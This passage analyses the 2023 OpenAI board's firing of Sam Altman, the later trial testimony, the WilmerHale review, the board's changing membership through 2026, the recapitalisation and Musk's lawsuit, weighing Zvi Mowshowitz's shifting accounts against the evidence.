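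These admissions weaken the memo as proof that Altman did everything Sutskever accused him of, but much less as evidence of why the directors fired him. At least three of the four had asked for or received the long memo about lying and mismanagement shortly before they voted, and Sutskever believed what he had written.

### The 2026 trial

Murati testified in a video deposition that Altman had not been telling the truth when he told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety board, as Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury*. She also said he would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite". Yet according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification for the firing because she feared the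 company would fall apart.

Murati could think that Altman deceived people and still regard his removal as a worse danger to the company. That would fit her behaviour in November 2023, which otherwise looks like a betrayal of the directors. She and other executives threatened to quit unless the directors explained the firing or resigned within thirty minutes. The Verge notes that hers was the first signature on the employee letter. By Hagey's account, the directors had kept quiet largely to protect her as a source, but they had not told her why they fired Altman. Mowshowitz could see no reason for keeping it from her.

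McCauley gave broader testimony, saying the board had "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and repeated crises caused by Altman's behaviour. She also said others at OpenAI were copying his dishonesty. The Mendocino Voice (2026) also reported her saying that the directors doubted their oversight of the business just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Toner told the court she was used to the board not being informed about things. Daily Journal described her testimony as alleging a pattern of secrecy and dishonesty. Shivon Zilis, who was on the board when ChatGPT came out, confirmed that directors had been extremely concerned that it was released without any communication to them. Her account agrees with Toner's on this point, though she is not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

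Altman denied the central charge, testifying, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to Wang (2026) in *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He spoke of "misunderstandings", criticised how the directors had removed him and called himself honest and trustworthy. The Mendocino Voice reported that Musk's lawyer responded by listing four people who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them: Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. They are not four independent witnesses to the same events, since much of what Sutskever knew came from Murati. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, but the case was about OpenAI's charitable purpose, and its outcome did not depend on whether the directors had been right to fire Altman.

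Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, had defended Altman's character in more general terms after the deposition became public, without answering the particular accusations. He predicted that history would find Altman "no more flawed than anyone, more virtuous than most". Achiam had recently criticised some of OpenAI's legal tactics, so he was not simply defending whatever the company did. Mowshowitz agreed that Altman was better than a typical replacement would be, but thought he had a severe problem with lying and manipulation, even by the standards of other chief executives.

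### Mowshowitz's two descriptions

In November 2025 Mowshowitz wrote that the firing was "mostly not a fight over AI safety" but was about "ordinary business issues", and that he had said so at the time. His November 2023 post only partly supports this. It described the conflict as a fight for control of OpenAI and its direction, between a chief executive who wanted to build and ship quickly and outside directors who "want a more cautious approach". He also listed actions that the directors might have held against Altman, several of which concerned safety. OpenAI had reportedly lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act, and he thought it reasonable to assume that Altman had expanded the company's products despite safety concerns. The founders of Anthropic had left at least partly over safety.

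The two descriptions agree that no safety emergency caused the firing. Even in 2023, Mowshowitz did not accuse the directors of trying to shut OpenAI down, and he warned that he did not know their motives. But a reader of the 2023 post would have thought that a dispute over how cautiously to build AGI lay behind the struggle, and that is not an ordinary business issue. As the evidence came in, his emphasis moved from control of the board to lying and management. The change was reasonable, but he would have been more accurate to acknowledge it.

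"Ordinary" is also too weak a word for what the witnesses said. McCauley connected the need for oversight to AI safety, and Wang reported Sutskever's concern that Altman's behaviour did not help keep AI development safe. Several of the alleged lies were about safety reviews. Most likely, the directors fired Altman because they did not trust him, and at least some of them cared so much about trust because of what OpenAI was building.

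### Who began the fight

Mowshowitz titled one section of *The Battle of the Board* "Altman Started it", referring to the attempt to remove Toner. Sutskever's testimony makes that hard to maintain. He had considered replacing Altman for a year or more, which means since autumn 2022 at the latest, about a year before Toner published her paper. He had been waiting for a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

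Sutskever himself said "planning" was the wrong word, because removing Altman had not been feasible. He also thought Toner's paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed her departure with Altman and at one point supported it. If he had been working steadily with the outside directors against Altman, he would have had little reason to help remove one of them, unless he was hiding his intentions or believed what Altman had allegedly told him about McCauley. Nothing in his testimony suggests that Toner, McCauley or D'Angelo had spent a year looking for a chance to fire Altman.

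Altman may well have made the first open move over board seats, but Sutskever already wanted to replace him for other reasons. Mowshowitz partly accepted this in 2025, when he wrote that Sutskever and Murati "came at the king" for very good reasons, combined with Altman's attempt to oust Toner. This account differs from one in which the board only defended itself. It also implies that Murati wanted Altman removed, but she testified that she wanted him to keep his job.

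## The new board and what the outcome meant for governance and safety

Altman's opponents had enough votes to fire him but could not make the decision last. Mowshowitz thinks the main reason was that they refused to explain it. They had no single damning incident to point to, and he supposed in *The Battle of the Board* that giving details might also have exposed them to lawsuits and made a settlement harder. He found another possible reason in December, when The New York Times reported that Altman had at first assured the directors he would support an interim chief executive. If they expected him to cooperate, they had less reason to accuse him in public. Altman was fighting them within hours, and Mowshowitz called the assurance a clear case of him saying something untrue. A reader thought this unfair, because Altman had never promised to support the board and apparently got on well with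 both interim chiefs, Murati and Shear.

The directors confronted Altman in private. *A History and a Proposal* quotes the New Yorker's account of a tense call after the firing, in which they pressed him to admit a pattern of deception and he replied, "I can't change my personality." Altman says he does not recall this. The staff heard nothing so specific, though their support mattered more to the directors' position than an admission from Altman.

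The executives did hear Toner's remark that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Mowshowitz defended her reasoning in November. In December he still accepted the logic but could not believe she had said it aloud, and he took it as proof that the board had no public relations adviser. He drafted a better answer for her, saying that OpenAI could carry on without Altman, who had promised to help with the transition, and that if Altman tried to wreck the company instead, he would prove himself unfit to lead it. One reader blamed everyone else for forgetting the Charter, under which OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe AGI, and compared Toner to a fire captain who tells trainees that they may have to enter a burning building. That is a fair defence of what she meant, but it would have done little to reassure executives who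 feared for the company that week.

Threats mattered as much as arguments. Executives threatened to resign by a deadline, then stayed when the directors ignored it. When they tried again, the board appointed Shear. The employee letter was harder to ignore, although Business Insider later reported that staff badly wanted to avoid working for Microsoft. An OpenAI researcher who writes as Roon disputed that report. Mowshowitz guessed that many employees would have followed Altman to Microsoft and many others would have gone elsewhere. Either way, OpenAI would have lost much of its staff.

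In *The Board Expands*, Mowshowitz thought the directors should have expected Altman to fight his dismissal. Altman was known to relish such fights, and with no equity he would lose no money if OpenAI collapsed. The company also depended on its staff and on Microsoft, and the directors had neither on their side. Mowshowitz acknowledged that dismissed chief executives rarely fight back as Altman did, and that Altman could have left to start a well-funded company.

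In November 2023 Mowshowitz wrote that Altman had played the political game "masterfully". Altman's team got its version of events into the press, let several of its own deadlines pass without losing credibility, and rallied the employees without committing anyone to anything. By 2025, in *Battle of the Board Redux*, he thought Altman had won "because the opposition played badly". The later judgement covers not just the five days of the crisis but also the months before, when Altman let his majority on the board disappear. Even for the five days, the later view seems closer to the truth, since the board had given Altman's team little to rebut. Mowshowitz had written in 2023 that the board "utterly failed in its communications".

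### Can the board fire Altman?

The philosopher Toby Ord concluded that the week had shown Altman's accountability to be a myth, because "we now know the board *can't* fire him". Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the evidence showed only that staff had refused to accept a decision nobody justified to them, and that they might have accepted a well-explained one. In *Altman Returns* Mowshowitz sided with Bensinger. He did not expect the new three-member board to fire Altman, but he predicted that if it did, it would handle the firing very differently and probably get a different result.

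He also pointed to Altman's statement that the leadership team was clearly ready to run the company without him. A reader replied that departing or returning bosses say such things out of politeness, and that nobody else could raise money the way Altman did.

Bensinger was right that the November events proved little. But Mowshowitz later moved towards Ord's conclusion without returning to the argument. By March 2024 he thought the directors could not fire Altman "without strong justification", and in 2025 he wrote that Altman's claim that the board could fire him meant very little in practice. No later board has tried to fire him, so the evidence for this is indirect and comes from who joined the board, who left the company and how the directors handled the investigation.

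### The three new directors

According to the Times, the old directors enthusiastically proposed Bret Taylor, whom both sides considered fair. D'Angelo suggested Larry Summers. D'Angelo and Altman both questioned Summers before agreeing to him.

Mowshowitz wrote on 22 November that the fight was "far from over", because Altman did not clearly control the new board and these three directors would choose the rest. D'Angelo had voted to fire Altman. Mowshowitz also described Summers as willing to accept uncomfortable conclusions and associated with effective altruism, though a reader asked what evidence he had for either claim.

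Mowshowitz learned less from the new directors' first statements. Taylor promised a board with experience "from technology to safety to policy", but Mowshowitz guessed that Taylor was new to questions of AI safety. He found no content in Summers's statement. Taylor also promised a review, but in weaker terms than Mowshowitz wanted, which he thought made it more likely that the new directors would never learn the full story, or never share it.

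By December he was "bullish on the new board". The Times had reported that the directors were staying silent while they investigated, although Altman's camp wanted them to clear his name quickly. Mowshowitz saw D'Angelo and two neutral arbiters with the standing that the old board had lacked. He then set out how he would judge the result:

- It would be very good if a clear majority of the full board were experienced people strongly committed to the mission and to preventing existential risk. He would then be happy for Altman to stay, provided the investigation found nothing that ruled it out.
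- It would be highly worrying if Altman gained effective control of the board. That could end well or disastrously, depending on his character.
- It would be a catastrophe if business interests and people indifferent to safety captured the board, whether or not Altman remained.

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers formed the committee that oversaw the review. In an 8 December update, OpenAI (2023) said the pair had interviewed several leading law firms before choosing two lawyers from WilmerHale. The firm went through more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with Toner and McCauley.

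OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's findings. The firm found that the board fired Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development, finances or statements to investors and customers. It concluded that the old board's announcement had accurately given its reasons. It criticised the directors for acting in haste, without a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and found that they had not expected to destabilise the company. These findings were more mixed than headlines about Altman being cleared suggested. The lawyers accepted that the directors distrusted Altman's candour, but the summary includes no finding on whether he had deceived them.

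Mowshowitz thought WilmerHale's investigation "probably was not real". His best evidence was a Washington Post report in which someone the firm had interviewed said it offered no way to share information confidentially. He took this to mean that nobody was eager to find wrongdoing by Altman. Gwern added that the review covered only the firing, not Altman's wider record. Lawyers investigating for a company usually cannot promise confidentiality, because the company decides what happens to the information, so the missing promise does not prove bad faith. But it would have discouraged employees from testifying against a chief executive who was already back in charge. After talking to Gwern, Mowshowitz softened his description to "only mostly fake", since Altman could not have been sure what the lawyers would find.

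Taylor and Summers defended it in The Economist in May 2024, replying to an article by Toner and McCauley. They wrote that both women had given ample input, and that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". They also played down Toner's complaint about ChatGPT, saying the model behind it had been available for more than eight months before the launch. Readers on the forum LessWrong noticed that this did not answer Toner's main accusation, that Altman had misled the old board. His openness with a new board that was deciding his future is weak evidence of how he treated the old one. One reader disagreed, arguing that lies to directors would surely have required his removal, so the lawyers had presumably found none. Sutskever's memo and the later testimony make that inference hard to defend.

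The New Yorker's 2026 article gave Mowshowitz's suspicion more support. OpenAI had still not released a report, and directors had learned the findings through oral briefings. Altman said he believed everyone who joined the board after his return had received a briefing. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors said doubts about the report's integrity might require another investigation. These sources are anonymous, but OpenAI could have settled much of the dispute by publishing a written report at any time since March 2024.

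### The expanded board and Gwern's forecasts

Three directors joined the board with Altman in March 2024. Desmond-Hellmann, a physician, had led the Gates Foundation, Seligman had been Sony's top lawyer and Simo ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. OpenAI also announced new governance guidelines, stricter conflict-of-interest rules, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and a committee on the company's mission.

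Mowshowitz had not heard of any of the three new directors. As far as he could tell, they had no technical knowledge of AI and had never expressed a view on existential risk. He worried that, with Sutskever, Brockman and Toner gone, nobody on the board except perhaps D'Angelo could check Altman's technical claims. He asked for one strong technical expert besides Altman and one advocate for existential-risk concerns. He conceded that the new directors had no known ties to Altman and might stand up to him in another crisis, but he expected them to leave him alone otherwise.

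Just before OpenAI announced the board, Gwern had concluded that Altman had won and attached probabilities to what would follow.

| Gwern's forecast, March 2024 | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Altman is still chief executive on 1 June | 85% | Yes |
| The new board includes Altman | 60% | Yes |
| Sutskever leaves or has a clearly smaller role by the end of the year | 90% | Yes, he left in May |
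| Murati leaves or has a clearly smaller role by the end of the year | 75% | Yes, she left that year |
| OpenAI does not release the full report | 85% | Correct so far |
| Serious efforts to build chip factories continue | 75% | Unclear, as Gwern set no date |
| Microsoft's observer gains a vote | 25% | No |

Excluding the chip factories, Gwern's average squared error is about 0.06, where zero is perfect and answering 50% every time would give 0.25. That is a good result, but most of the forecasts depend on one judgement, that Altman had won. The forecast about Murati was the boldest, because she had just denied the Times story and Altman was publicly thanking her. Mowshowitz had written that what happened to her would be the best sign of what Altman believed about her part in the firing. The New Yorker reported that after she left and founded a startup, Josh Kushner, an investor and ally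 of Altman, told her in a call that former colleagues saw her as an "enemy". A representative for Kushner said the account lacked context, and Altman said he had not known of the call.

### Safety staff and safety promises

OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Four people who worked on or with the team told The New Yorker that it got between 1% and 2%. When Jan Leike complained, Murati reportedly told him that the promise had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it kept its best hardware for profitable work. OpenAI dissolved the team when Sutskever and Leike left. Within weeks, Altman said he would lead a new safety and security committee, according to *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024).

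Mowshowitz wrote in 2025 that OpenAI had been "effectively purged" of most of its strongest alignment researchers, probably in large part as a result of the battle. He also cited exit agreements that barred departing staff from revealing that the agreements existed and put their equity at risk if they criticised the company. "Purged" is a strong word, since most of the researchers resigned. The link to the firing is also uncertain, because OpenAI might have broken its computing promise under any board if the promise was never realistic. But the outcome did remove directors to whom Leike could have taken his complaint with some hope of action.

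Roon, who works on alignment at OpenAI, replied in 2026 that the alignment group was still among the company's largest research programmes and among those with the most computing power. Mowshowitz accepted that the group did useful work, but thought most of it concerned current systems and their near successors. He saw no serious plan for controlling AI far smarter than people.

Despite his criticisms, Mowshowitz called Altman "above replacement" in March 2024 and said he would take him "in a heartbeat" over the heads of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Mistral. He would have preferred Shear, but only if every other employee stayed. A year later he still rated OpenAI's conduct above that of DeepSeek, Meta and xAI, and below Anthropic's. So his complaint is mainly about supervision. He thinks a chief executive with Altman's strengths and faults needs a board that understands the technology and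 is willing to stop him.

### The recapitalisation and the lawsuit

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI replaced its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept formal control and received a stake of about 26%. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the plan for a year and obtained commitments on governance. *The OpenAI Governance Transition*, written as an alternative to Mowshowitz's account, focuses on the duties of a public benefit corporation because its author thinks commentators neglect them.

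Mowshowitz calls the change the second-largest theft in human history. He argues that investors received the profits above the old cap, which had been due to the nonprofit, "in exchange for nothing", though he grants that the cap could not have lasted in practice. At the $852 billion valuation given by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the nonprofit's 26% stake would be worth about $220 billion. Whether that is fair compensation depends on how large the profits above the cap would have been. If AGI is as valuable as OpenAI's founders expected, the nonprofit gave up far more.

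The new structure also replaced the single board with two, one for the foundation and one for the company. The New Yorker found that all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The foundation can hardly act as an independent check on the company when nearly all its directors would be overseeing themselves.

Musk's lawsuit was the main legal challenge to these changes. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and he wanted the court to remove Altman, undo the for-profit structure and, as Fortune (2026) reported, direct $150 billion to a charitable trust. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors found unanimously that he had sued too late. They deliberated for two hours, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed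 the case, saying substantial evidence supported it. Musk called the decision a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal, as PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reported. Michigan Public (2026) noted that the jurors had avoided the central questions in the case. The dismissal left Altman and the new structure in place without settling whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

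### The board in late 2026

Taylor chairs both boards, and Inside Philanthropy describes D'Angelo as the longest-serving director. Gwern had expected Altman to gradually fill the board with loyalists, but the recent appointments do not clearly fit that pattern. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that OpenAI added David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY in July 2026. The company was then considering a stock market listing in 2027.

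The appointment closest to what Mowshowitz had asked for came in September, when Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, now chairs. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining both the foundation's and the company's boards, but according to the OpenAI Foundation's own notice, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) reports his reasons for joining. He said he saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" and that OpenAI was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level.

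Some of Christiano's peers were dismayed. One former OpenAI affiliate, commenting on his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, wrote that ties to the company had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the commenter, "to behave in low-integrity ways". The commenter expected Christiano to be less willing to speak honestly about AGI companies.

Of the three outcomes Mowshowitz described in December 2023, OpenAI has since mostly been closest to the worrying one. Altman has been in effective control, and the board has seldom visibly resisted him. The arrival of bankers before a stock market listing moves OpenAI towards the outcome Mowshowitz called a catastrophe, while Christiano's arrival moves it the other way. But one safety specialist is far from the clear majority Mowshowitz hoped for, and Christiano has no vote on the company's board, which would normally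 decide whether to dismiss the chief executive.
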